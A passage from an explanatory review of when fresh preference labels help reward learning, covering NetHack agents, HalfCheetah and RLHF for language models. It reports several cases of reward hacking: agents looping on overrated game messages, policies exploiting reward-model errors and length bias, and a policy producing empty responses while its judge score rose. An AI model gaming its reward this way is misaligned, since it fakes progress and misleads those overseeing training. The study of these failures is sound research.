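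Alternatively, they discouraged repetition by showing the judge pairs of observation sequences instead of pairs of single observations, and changing the prompt to steer it away from repetitive sequences. The reward then had to be *non-Markovian*, meaning it depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. A Markovian reward would score the hundredth identical message the same as the first.

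The main chart shows normalised game score, dungeon level and number of distinct places the agent explored. Online elicitation with a history-dependent reward performed comparably to the count-based version. Offline elicitation with a reward based only on the current observation did badly. This comparison changes both the timing of elicitation and the type of reward, so Klissarov and colleagues examine these changes in more detail in an appendix chart. They conclude that successful exploration depended on both online elicitation and a history-dependent reward. They describe offline elicitation as causing a performance collapse, and write that a Markovian reward can do equally badly.

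The collapse is therefore a failure of offline elicitation. Only the online version with a history-dependent reward worked, and nothing in the experiment suggests that fresh labels did harm. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the failures of the Markovian reward to the missing history.

They say only that frequent policy updates probably caused the offline collapse, which fits their argument that a fixed heuristic becomes outdated.

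The paper leaves out details needed to test this: the number of labels in each condition, how often the researchers refitted the online reward model, and which policies produced the offline sequences. Its prompt for online elicitation has the same wording as the standard prompt and doesn't mention repetition.

### Learning the reward during play

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) also compares offline and online rewards on NetHack, and reports how many messages were labelled. It introduces ONI, a system that trains the policy and the reward model at the same time. As the agent plays, ONI sends some of the newest game messages to a language model for labelling. The game runs much faster than the language model can label, so a typical run of 2 billion steps yields about 810,000 labelled messages, or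 0.04% of all observations.

Zheng and colleagues tried three kinds of reward:

- *Retrieval* asks the judge whether a single message is helpful, stores the answer and gives unlabelled messages a reward of zero.
- *Classification* asks the same question but trains a model on the answers, so that it can also score new messages.
- *Ranking* asks the judge to compare two messages and fits a Bradley-Terry model, as Motif does.

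Only the ranking version elicits preferences between outputs. The others are still useful for comparing a reward learned during training with one fixed in advance.

The four tasks were maximising the game score, finding the Oracle, reaching the staircase on the third level, and reaching the staircase on the fourth. Every agent trained for 2 billion steps, with five runs per method. The classification version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still performed well. Ranking gave no significant improvement over classification, and retrieval often did almost as well. When Zheng and colleagues trained agents without any reward from the game, classification beat Motif on three of the four measures of progress, which were experience level, dungeon level, gold and places explored.

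ONI's main advantage is that it needs no existing dataset. Motif's dataset took another billion steps to collect, and the agent that collected it needed the game score as a reward, even when the final task was something else. A developer whose task has no useful reward might not be able to build such a dataset.

But the comparison provides little evidence that online labels produce a better final policy. Motif's frozen reward didn't collapse in these runs either, and it was ahead on the Oracle task. Using four GPUs for the judge instead of one greatly increased the number of labels without significantly changing performance on the two tasks tested. The classification version did about as well when Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in 100.

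Which messages the judge saw mattered more. In one version of ONI's ranking method, Zheng and colleagues stored each distinct message only once before drawing pairs, and the agent failed to learn even though labels kept arriving during training. The list levelled off at about 70,000 messages, so any particular message would then appear in only about one pair in 35,000. This was also true of the blank message, which NetHack shows most of the time and whose score therefore affects the agent constantly. They suspect that comparing the blank message so rarely caused the failure, and the method worked once they kept the duplicates. Fresh labels help little if they rarely cover what the policy encounters most often.

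### What caused the collapse?

The results of Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues in 2023, Klissarov and colleagues in 2024 and Zheng and colleagues make more sense side by side.

| Reward | New labels during training | Count | Reward depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | No | Yes | Current message | Worked |
| Motif without the count | No | No | Current message | Failed |
| Offline elicitation, 2024 | No | No | Current observation or a sequence | Collapsed |
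| Online elicitation, 2024 | Yes | No | Sequence of observations | Worked |
| ONI, classification | Yes | Yes | Current message | Worked |
| Word similarity | No | Yes | Current message | Worked |
| Word similarity without the count | No | No | Current message | Failed |

The word-similarity reward, a baseline from the ONI experiments, has no judge and measures how closely the words in a message resemble the words in a description of the goal. With the count, it matched or came close to Motif and ONI on the main tasks. Zheng and colleagues also tested it without the count on three tasks, and its success rate was zero on all of them.

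Every fixed reward in the table worked with the count and failed without it. Klissarov and colleagues reused Motif's environment and training algorithm in 2024, so Motif's policy must also have changed often while its reward model stayed frozen. Frequent policy updates may have been necessary for the collapse, but they can't have caused it by themselves.

The count limits how much an agent can gain from any one error in the reward model. If a message has a score of 1 and the agent triggers it again and again, its total reward from that message is

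$$1 + \frac{1}{2^3} + \frac{1}{3^3} + \frac{1}{4^3} + \cdots \approx 1.2.$$

With the count, a thousand repetitions of a message earn only 20% more reward than a single one. Without it, they earn a thousand times as much, so an agent that can trigger an overrated message at will may get more reward from it than from everything else in the game.

Something similar happened when Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues removed the count from Motif. The judge favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which makes sense for a human player, but the agent's action set didn't allow it. The agent got stuck in endless loops, pursuing goals it could never achieve. The judge's preferences were unsuitable for this agent from the start, rather than having become outdated, and the count had kept the damage small.

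Motif's reward was also never completely frozen, because the count responded immediately to whatever the current policy was repeating, even though the reward model stayed the same. Online labels could have played a similar role in 2024. If a new policy finds a loop, its repetitive sequences go to the judge, the judge prefers something more varied, and the next version of the reward model scores the loop lower. Offline labels can lower the loop's score only if the old policies fell into similar loops.

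Motif's success depended on the content of the messages as well as the count. When Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues gave every message a reward of 1 in place of the judge's preferences, the result was not competitive with Motif.

Motif's reward model also had a simpler task than a history-dependent one, because it scored one message at a time. Judging by the ONI runs, agents at this level meet only about 70,000 distinct messages, so a dataset from every stage of training can cover the common ones well. But 70,000 messages can form 4.9 billion ordered pairs, and even more longer sequences. Most will never occur, but a new policy can easily produce an unfamiliar sequence of familiar messages. Switching to sequences may therefore have worsened distribution shift as well as removing the count. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a frozen reward worked for single messages and not for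 sequences.

Another result from the 2024 paper suggests that rewards for single observations can stay relevant as the policy changes. Klissarov and colleagues compared a reward model based on fixed preferences with the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, at different stages of training. In Wordle, NetHack and a robotics environment called MetaWorld, the correlation rose as the policy improved. If the preferences had been losing their relevance, it would probably have fallen. However, the correlation across many states can be high even when the reward model badly overrates a few of them, and a policy will exploit those states.

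### Controls that would separate the causes

The simplest missing experiment is to restore the count by dividing the history-dependent reward by it. If offline elicitation then works, the collapse came mainly from unlimited repetition. If it still collapses, the sequence model probably has errors that don't depend on repetition.

An experiment could also test whether labels have to arrive *during* training or only have to cover the right behaviour. Researchers could save every label from a successful online run, fit a reward model to all of them, freeze it and train a new policy from scratch. If the new policy succeeds, good coverage is enough. That result would also fit Motif, whose offline data came from a whole training run.

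In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained new agents on reward functions that had been learned online and then frozen. The task was HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward.

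Longer training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to agents that couldn't yet run. The original agent avoided this problem because it could already run by the time the labels concentrated on good running. The researchers didn't find a significant effect of this kind in a simpler grid environment, so it may depend on the task.

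An online reward model can thus work well for the policy that trained alongside it and fail for another one. A fair test needs a saved dataset that includes the early labels, which are easy to leave out. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model trained only on the most recent 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500 labels it no longer used the first 2,500.

Differences between reward models could also make the result harder to interpret. In a grid world with two rooms, McKinney and colleagues found that new agents trained on a single reward model sometimes did much better than the original agent and almost as often did much worse, earning close to zero reward. When they averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same in both cases, so the problem could not be detected from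 their performance.

Researchers could also test the explanation based on frequent policy updates more directly. During an offline run, they could regularly ask the judge to compare the current policy's sequences, but use the answers only to measure the reward model's accuracy. If accuracy falls before the game score does, stale preferences are a likely cause. If the reward model still predicts the judge's answers while the agent goes round in circles, the problem is the judge's preferences, and collecting more of them wouldn't help.

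## How much does online elicitation help in training language models?

Experiments with language models are less ambiguous than the NetHack results. In the best of them, researchers give two policies the same number of labels and vary whether the judge compares only early outputs or later ones as well. Online elicitation usually does better, and one recent system needed less than a tenth as many labels as its offline baseline. But many experiments that compare "online" with "offline" training collect no new preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the value of new queries.

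### Early evidence, 2019–2023

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They used 60,000 labels to train an offline policy and the same number to train an online policy. Both policies were trained on their own new summaries during reinforcement learning, so the main difference was which summaries the labellers had compared.

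The researchers then took 1,024 articles from each dataset and had three labellers vote on which policy's summary was better. The online policy won on 65% of the news articles and 64% of the Reddit posts. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but 64% is safer to use because it comes from the full table of evaluations. On the Elo scale, 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points and 71% to about 155.

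With 1,024 articles, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but differences between training runs matter more. On the Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat an online policy with 30,000 labels only 40% of the time. If that reversal is noise, as Ziegler and colleagues suspect, chance can produce a 60–40 split between two runs, and 64–36 is only slightly more lopsided. The evidence is stronger because the online policy won on both datasets. It also scored higher on ROUGE, a set of metrics that count the words a summary shares with a human-written one, by about 3 points on the news articles and 0.1 on the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues warn that even the 3-point lead could be largely noise, because they could not afford many training runs with human labellers.

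The offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. The online policy's summaries were more reliable, but mostly because it copied whole sentences from the source text, a habit the labellers tended to reward.

Online elicitation made no visible difference on the two style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues asked for continuations of book excerpts that were either positive or vividly descriptive, and used 5,000 labels per policy. The online and offline policies tied exactly on sentiment, and the online policy won 52% of the time on descriptiveness. Raising the number of offline labels to 20,000 also barely helped, as the policies with more labels won 52% and 53% of the time. Since four times as many labels hardly improved the policies, labels on newer outputs probably wouldn't improve them much either.

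The AI company Anthropic ran a better-controlled test in 2022 while training a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked to the models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The first 44,000 comparisons came from a model before reinforcement learning. Another 52,000 came from the same model with *rejection sampling*, also called best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 responses per prompt. The last 22,000 came from a series of policies trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic updated about once a week for five weeks.

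Anthropic's researchers wanted these later comparisons because they thought their reward models had been trained on too few good responses. They had split their existing labels in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half to test how reliable high scores were. When they trained a policy against one of the reward models, the two models' scores agreed at first and then diverged, with the unused model giving the lower score. The policy was evidently exploiting errors in the model it was trained against that the other model didn't share.

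Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the later comparisons, but those policies also had about 20% more labels and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two new policies with identical settings, each against its own frozen reward model. One reward model learned from the 44,000 early comparisons and the other from about 15,000 of each kind. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy whose reward model learned from the mixture.

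This is close to the missing NetHack experiment with saved labels. All the labels existed before the new policies started training, so the benefit came from the range of outputs the labels covered and didn't depend on collecting them while the policy was changing.

A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of labels on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's researchers also believed that their crowdworkers had improved at the task during the project. Later labels may have been more useful partly for that reason, although good responses are harder to tell apart.

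Meta used batched elicitation to train Llama 2 in 2023. Annotators delivered comparisons every week, more than a million in total, and Meta used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round of tuning, the team collected preferences on the latest models' outputs to keep the reward model accurate as the chat model changed. Annotators usually compared responses from two variants of the model, which made the pairs more varied.

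As a check on overoptimisation, Meta also scored its models with a separate reward model trained on public datasets. The two scores had not diverged, and the team suspected that the regular updates were helping to prevent this. With GPT-4 as the judge, the last version of Llama 2 won more than 60% of its comparisons with ChatGPT. But each version had more labels than the one before, and other parts of the training changed too, so we can't credit all of the improvement to fresher labels.

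Meta also had problems when it relied too heavily on recent outputs. It fine-tuned the third version of its model only on responses sampled from the second, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems. From then on, the team included the best responses from all earlier rounds.

### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of small language models, on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other topics. Their online system needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match an offline system that used 200,000.

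During the experiment, a reward model supplied the labels instead of people. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on human preferences. It scored two responses and used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the probability that one would be preferred over the other. The label was then drawn at random with that probability, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won.

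Asghari and colleagues collected one label per prompt, in batches of 64, and compared four algorithms:

- *Offline RLHF* draws every labelled pair from the starting model.
- *Periodic RLHF* is batched elicitation in rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. After each round, a new reward model and a new policy start from scratch and train on all the labels so far.
- *Online RLHF* keeps the same reward model and policy and updates both after every 64 labels.
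- *Information-directed exploration* is online RLHF with a rule for choosing informative pairs to send to the judge.

Periodic RLHF cannot differ from offline RLHF until the first 25,600 labels have been collected, and by then the exploring system had overtaken the result that offline RLHF reached with 200,000 labels. Shorter rounds work better but require more retraining. The online algorithms avoid this retraining by adjusting the existing models.

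For each prompt, the online algorithm samples 16 responses and sends two of them, chosen at random, to the judge. It updates the reward model with the resulting labels and then trains the policy on pairs of responses. If the reward model puts the probability that response $Y$ beats response $Y'$ at $p$, the algorithm changes the log-probability of $Y$ with a weight of

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon.$$

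A positive weight makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Asghari and colleagues call the small constant $\epsilon$ an "affirmative nudge". Suppose $p$ is 0.7. Without the nudge, $Y$ gets a weight of 0.2 and, when the algorithm processes the pair in reverse order, $Y'$ gets −0.2. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the weights would be 0.25 and −0.15, so the push towards the better response would be stronger than the push away from the worse one.

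Without the nudge, the online policy improved for a while and then collapsed, even though new labels kept arriving. Adding the nudge worked better than going back to a policy saved before the collapse or lowering the learning rate to delay it.

Another ablation removed the reward model and updated the policy directly from the judge's labels. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the full online algorithm. One likely reason is that a reward model makes more use of each label. With one, the policy trains on the two responses the judge compared and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16. It then trains on another 64 prompts that the judge doesn't label.

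The exploration rule uses an *ensemble*, a set of 100 small networks that share the main body of the reward model. Each member adds the output of a network trained on the labels to the output of a fixed random network. The random networks make the members' predictions differ until there are enough labels to make them agree. For each prompt, the algorithm compares all 120 pairs of the 16 responses and queries the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble. The ensemble and its related components increase the size of the reward model by less than 5%.

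In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so the judge's choice would show which one it prefers.

Online RLHF did much better than offline RLHF even without this rule, and the rule improved it further. It is unclear how much of the total gain comes from the timing of the labels. The offline algorithm trained its policy on random pairs of responses, whereas the online algorithms also used the best and worst of 16 responses and had the nudge. All four algorithms penalised the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent parameters, so nothing tied the offline policy to the starting model. A conventional KL penalty might have made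 the offline baseline stronger, although Asghari and colleagues did guard against overoptimisation by keeping the saved policy with the highest win rate on test prompts.

The simulated judge also made the task easier because its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, matching the reward models' assumption, while people's choices may not. The same judge was then used to measure the final win rates. This is a fair test of how quickly each algorithm learns the judge's preferences, but it can't detect a policy that has learned to exploit the judge.

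Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would match a billion offline labels with a million online ones, a 1,000-fold gain. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each algorithm's results,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The curve assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison with the starting model, and that the remaining shortfall shrinks as a power of $n$.

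When the two curves are set equal, the number of offline labels needed also grows as a power of the number of online labels. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at a million imply a power of about 2.2. With a power of 2, the gain at a million labels would be only 500-fold. The projection is therefore sensitive to small errors in the fit, and it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment used.

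### New labels or new samples?

In the controlled comparisons so far, the offline policy also trained on its own new outputs, but its rewards were based on an older set of labels. Much of the recent research on language models instead holds the labels or the judge fixed and varies whether the policy learns from old or new responses.

Scoring new responses with a frozen reward model adds no information about the judge's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting the reward model can only lose information. They prove that training a policy against a reward model gives the same result as DPO on the original comparisons if optimisation is perfect and the reward models and policies can express exactly the same set of reward functions.

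In practice, they found a clear difference. Swamy and colleagues used one set of human comparisons of Reddit summaries to train policies with DPO and to fit a reward model. For the "online" version, they sampled 25 new summaries per post, had the reward model rank them, and ran DPO on the best and worst. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then compared the results with human-written summaries. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

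| Training | 1.4-billion-parameter policy | 2.8-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | Not listed |
| New samples from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| New samples from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

DPO on new samples from the starting model took the same number of training steps as offline DPO and used no extra labels, so neither extra training nor extra labels explains the gap.

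Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from relatively few comparisons, and the policy then only has to find responses that score well. DPO has to learn to write good summaries directly from the same comparisons. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a larger one did.

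If their explanation is right, new samples should stop helping when judging is as hard as writing. They first tested this with two-word summaries, where the online step raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that rewards matching a hidden reference summary. To judge well, a reward model would in effect have to encode the reference, and a model that encoded it could write it out. With ROUGE-L, the online step changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

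These results fit the explanation, but both tests changed the judge as well as the difficulty of the task. The two-word task used labels from GPT-4o, and the other test used ROUGE-L, which is a formula. The results still show that new samples add little on some tasks, even when the same procedure works well on ordinary summaries.

Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model labelled the existing pairs of responses and later evaluated the trained policies. The offline policy was trained directly on those pairs, while the online policy was trained on new pairs it generated itself, which a frozen 770-million-parameter preference model ranked. At equal KL divergence, the online policy generally did better. Its best result was also higher on every dataset, with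 the widest gaps on summarisation and helpfulness.

The online policy may have done better because it learned from a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. On most of the datasets, this policy did little better than the ordinary offline one, even though it had the same pairs and labels as the online policy. The main exception was general chat, where it came close to the online result. The order of the pairs therefore mattered, but a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

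The advantage of online training depended on the training method, a relative of DPO. When Tang and colleagues instead trained policies to imitate the preferred responses, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The gap between online and offline training also narrowed on two of three tasks when they used larger policies. Offline training may therefore do worse partly because DPO-like methods work less well on old pairs, which a team could address without collecting new preferences.

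Better responses didn't always make better training data either. When both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, a new policy trained on those pairs improved only slightly. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked much better. McKinney and colleagues saw a similar problem in HalfCheetah agents whose rewards were learned from labels that mostly covered good running.

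*LIONs* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how many offline pairs a set of new samples could replace. The researchers started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy already trained on 10,000 offline pairs, then trained it on up to 10,000 pairs of its own responses. Pair-RM, an existing preference model, chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt.

| Training data | Chat score | Knowledge and reasoning score |
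|---|---|---|
| 10,000 offline pairs | 12.7 | 55.3 |
| 100,000 offline pairs | 14.9 | 56.0 |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 1,000 online | 12.7 | 55.3 |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 5,000 online | 13.4 | 55.3 |
| 10,000 offline pairs, then 10,000 online | 14.6 | 55.3 |

On the chat benchmark, 10,000 online pairs helped almost as much as 90,000 additional offline pairs. The online pairs did not improve knowledge or reasoning. Yu and colleagues suggest that a policy is unlikely to learn new facts or skills from responses it generated.

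The online and offline pairs in this comparison differed in their judges and prompts as well as their responses. People and versions of GPT-4 had judged the offline pairs, whereas Pair-RM judged the online ones, so the policy may have learned preferences that its offline pairs didn't contain. The online prompts all came from UltraFeedback, which supplied only 23% of the offline pairs, so part of the apparent efficiency could come from prompts that better suited the chat benchmark.

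### How recent do the samples need to be?

Training called "online" can still use old samples. Swamy et al. and Yu et al. each sampled one batch of responses before a round of DPO, and the policy moved away from those responses as it trained. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) calls almost the same procedure "offline". Lanchantin, Chen et al. kept the judge fixed and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that generates responses.

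The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In the fully online runs, the current policy generated every response. In the "semi-online" runs, a copy of the policy generated the responses, and the researchers updated that copy every 5, 10 or 100 training steps. In the offline runs, they never updated it. They also tried GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses.

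For mathematics, a program checked each answer against the correct one. For chat, the fixed reward model Athene-RM-8B ranked the responses, and GPT-4 judged the trained policies on the AlpacaEval benchmark with a correction for length.

| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable |
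| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | Not listed | 78.7% |
| Fully online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Semi-online DPO did about as well as fully online DPO, and both did much better than offline DPO. Standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the small differences there among the online and semi-online methods mean little. On chat, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, but that interval covered about three passes through the data because there were only 1,000 prompts.

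The mathematics result helps separate the effect of new samples from the effect of new labels. A program that checks answers is just as accurate after the policy changes, so outdated preferences can't explain why the offline policy finished 5 points behind the fully online one. An online policy may therefore beat an offline one for reasons unrelated to elicitation.

The experiment also suggests that teams can generate responses in large batches without losing much. It doesn't show how long they can wait before collecting new preferences, because the researchers never refitted a reward model. Training might work well with samples that are 100 steps old but still require new labels after 1,000 steps, or it might require fresher samples but no new labels by then.

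The comparisons differ in what they held constant:

| Comparison | Did the labels cover newer outputs? | Did both policies train on new samples? | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Yes, in the online run | Yes | Noise between runs |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Yes, in the mixture | Yes | Labellers may have improved |
| Asghari and colleagues | Yes, in the online runs | Yes | Several other changes to the algorithm |
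| Swamy and colleagues | No | No | Only one policy used a reward model |
| Tang and colleagues | No | No | Only one policy used a preference model |
| Yu and colleagues | Only through a fixed preference model | No | Different judge and prompts |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Only through a fixed judge | No | One type of starting model |

The comparisons by Ziegler and colleagues and by Anthropic come closest to measuring the value of new labels alone, and both are several years old. Asghari and colleagues used a newer model and far more varied prompts, but part of their tenfold gain comes from improvements that an offline system could partly adopt.

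### Where new labels could still help

New samples can raise a policy's performance without making the reward model more accurate. Tang and colleagues found that their fixed preference model agreed less often with the gold model on the online policy's latest pairs as the policy moved away from the original data. Both the online and offline policies overoptimised.

Lanchantin and colleagues saw one form of this problem. The reward model Athene-RM-8B tends to favour long responses, and their chat policies produced longer and longer ones during online and semi-online training. To deal with this, the researchers adjusted scores for length when they chose which saved policy to keep. Sampling more responses could not have removed the bias, since the same reward model would have ranked them. A judge who compared some of the long responses with shorter ones could have supplied the information needed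 to correct it, unless the judge also preferred length.

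## When do fresh comparisons teach the reward model little?

A policy that has learned to write long answers will probably give two long responses to the same prompt, so a judge's choice between them reveals little about how much length matters. Fresh, accurate labels on the current policy's outputs can therefore teach the reward model almost nothing.

### How much one comparison can teach

Statisticians use *Fisher information* to measure how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to a Bradley-Terry reward model that multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results. With a single feature, comparing responses A and B provides this much information about the weight:

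$$I = p(1-p)\,(x_A - x_B)^2.$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the feature's values in the two responses, and $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers A. If the true weight is 1, the difference in the feature is also the difference in reward:

| Difference | Chance that the better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
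| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

A comparison with a difference of 2 provides about 42 times as much information as one with a difference of 0.2, so developers need about 42 times as many of the closer comparisons to estimate the weight equally well. The standard error after $n$ labels is roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$. After 100 labels, it is about 0.15 for the wider difference and 1.0 for the narrower one, which is as large as the weight.

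A comparison becomes more informative as the reward difference between the two responses grows to about 2.4, then less informative as the judge's answer becomes too predictable. Shen and colleagues liken comparisons with very large differences to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

An evenly split comparison can also be informative if the two responses differ in ways that cancel out. Suppose one response is more accurate by 2 units, the other is clearer by 2 units, and both features have a weight of 1. The judge is equally likely to pick either, but the choice depends on the gap between the two weights. The comparison provides $0.25 \times 2^2 = 1$ unit of information about that gap, more than any comparison in the table provides about a single weight. Two nearly identical responses also split the judge evenly, but comparing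 them teaches the reward model almost nothing.

In some of the Atari games that Christiano and colleagues used, both clips in a comparison often earned zero reward, so the simulated judge reported a tie. They note that ties still give the reward model significant information as long as they aren't too common. If two clips look different but the judge rates them equally, the visible differences probably don't matter.

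### When the policy repeats itself

In the earlier example with behaviours A, B and C, the policy with the weakest KL penalty chose C about 91% of the time, so about 82% of random pairs from that policy compare C with itself. The Bradley-Terry model gives each side of such a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever score C has, so the label can't change the score.

The remaining pairs were enough to expose the error in C's score. Suppose the developers then refit the reward model, it scores all three behaviours correctly, and they train the policy again from the starting model with the same penalty. The new policy chooses B about 96% of the time and A about 4%. Of the next 1,000 random pairs, about 921 compare a behaviour with itself and only 79 compare A with B. The starting model produced about 419 comparisons of A with B per 1,000, so its outputs are more than five times as useful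 as the new policy's for learning how much better B is than A.

Reinforcement learning makes a language model's responses less varied, though they are still rarely identical. Anthropic's researchers worried in 2022 that this would limit the variety of the comparisons they collected online, so they showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds.

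*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme loss of variety in a small language model, Gemma-2B, trained using online DPO with the reward model Beaver as the judge. Responses to 16 test prompts averaged 206 characters at the start and 97 after 100 steps. By step 500, all 16 were empty, even though the policy's Beaver score was still higher than at the start. Comparing two empty responses provides no information, so collecting more pairs from that policy would not have helped it recover.

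A simple precaution is to generate more responses than the judge will see. A random pair from the policy that favours C contains two different behaviours only 17% of the time. If the developers draw 16 responses and pick two with different behaviours whenever they can, that rises to about 80%. Asghari and colleagues also made their queries more varied by changing how they picked each token (a word or part of a word) in a response. They always took the most likely token when evaluating their policies, but sampled from the five most likely when generating responses for the judge.

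### Closer calls as the policy improves

Anthropic's 2022 project provides a rough measure of how much harder the comparisons become. A preference model trained on all the project's data predicted crowdworkers' choices in held-out comparisons 74% of the time for responses from the original model, 70% for those from rejection sampling and 67% for those from policies trained with reinforcement learning. If every pair in a set had the same difference in score, 74% would correspond to a difference of about 1.05 and 67% to about 0.71.

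Crowdworkers also rated how strongly they preferred the winner, and the researchers excluded the closest calls by dropping every comparison with the weakest rating. Accuracy fell even among the remaining pairs, for which the crowdworkers had expressed a clearer preference.

Still, lower accuracy doesn't prove that the labels were less useful. The researchers suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, partly because their scores are closer together, and that the preference model had seen too few of them. If a shortage of examples was the main cause, the remedy would be more labels of the same kind. The later comparisons did help in Anthropic's controlled test, even though they were harder to predict.

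While Meta was training Llama 2, annotators rated the preferred response in each comparison as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Over 14 batches, the share of comparisons rated negligibly better rose sharply and the share rated significantly better fell, even though annotators usually compared responses from two different versions of the model.

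Meta attributes the change to better models, which left annotators choosing between two good responses. But Meta also changed its instructions during the project, moving annotators from simple prompts to harder ones, so better models may not explain the whole change.

The final helpfulness reward model found the close calls hard to predict:

| Annotators' rating of the winner | Reward model's accuracy |
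|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Annotators also agreed less often when the responses were similar, so noisy labels were part of the problem. But Meta's reward models kept improving with more data throughout the project. The batches also grew from about 5,600 comparisons to 249,000, which may have made up for weaker labels.

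### When both attempts fail

Close calls also occur at the beginning of training, when all the policy's attempts are poor. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to compare a simulated robot's attempts at tasks such as pressing a button, with each attempt given as a list of coordinates. In one pair, the robot's arm drifted upwards with large movements in one attempt and moved backwards and to the left with small movements in the other. Neither attempt reached the button, and it isn't obvious which was better.

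Tu and colleagues call this problem "query ambiguity". On average, the judge picked the attempt with the higher true reward only 58.2% of the time, and the policy performed poorly throughout training.

Their first remedy was to ask the judge about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and discard the pair if it chose differently. This raised accuracy to 64.8%, partly by removing the hardest pairs. Recording the discarded pairs as ties worked less well. An inconsistent answer may mean only that the judge can't tell which attempt is better, whereas a tie trains the reward model to treat them as equally good. Christiano and colleagues made the same distinction in 2017, when they let people mark two clips as impossible to compare and left those pairs out of the data.

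Tu and colleagues then had the language model generate a more successful attempt from the same starting position, and added it to the reward model's training data as preferred over the better of the two real attempts. The same judge's accuracy rose to 72.3% because the policy improved and produced attempts that were easier to rank. If the judge's errors are random, one label with 72.3% accuracy is worth about seven with 58.2%, since a label's value grows roughly with the square of its advantage over chance. With both remedies, the robot did about as well as one trained on labels from the true reward.

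### Choosing pairs by disagreement

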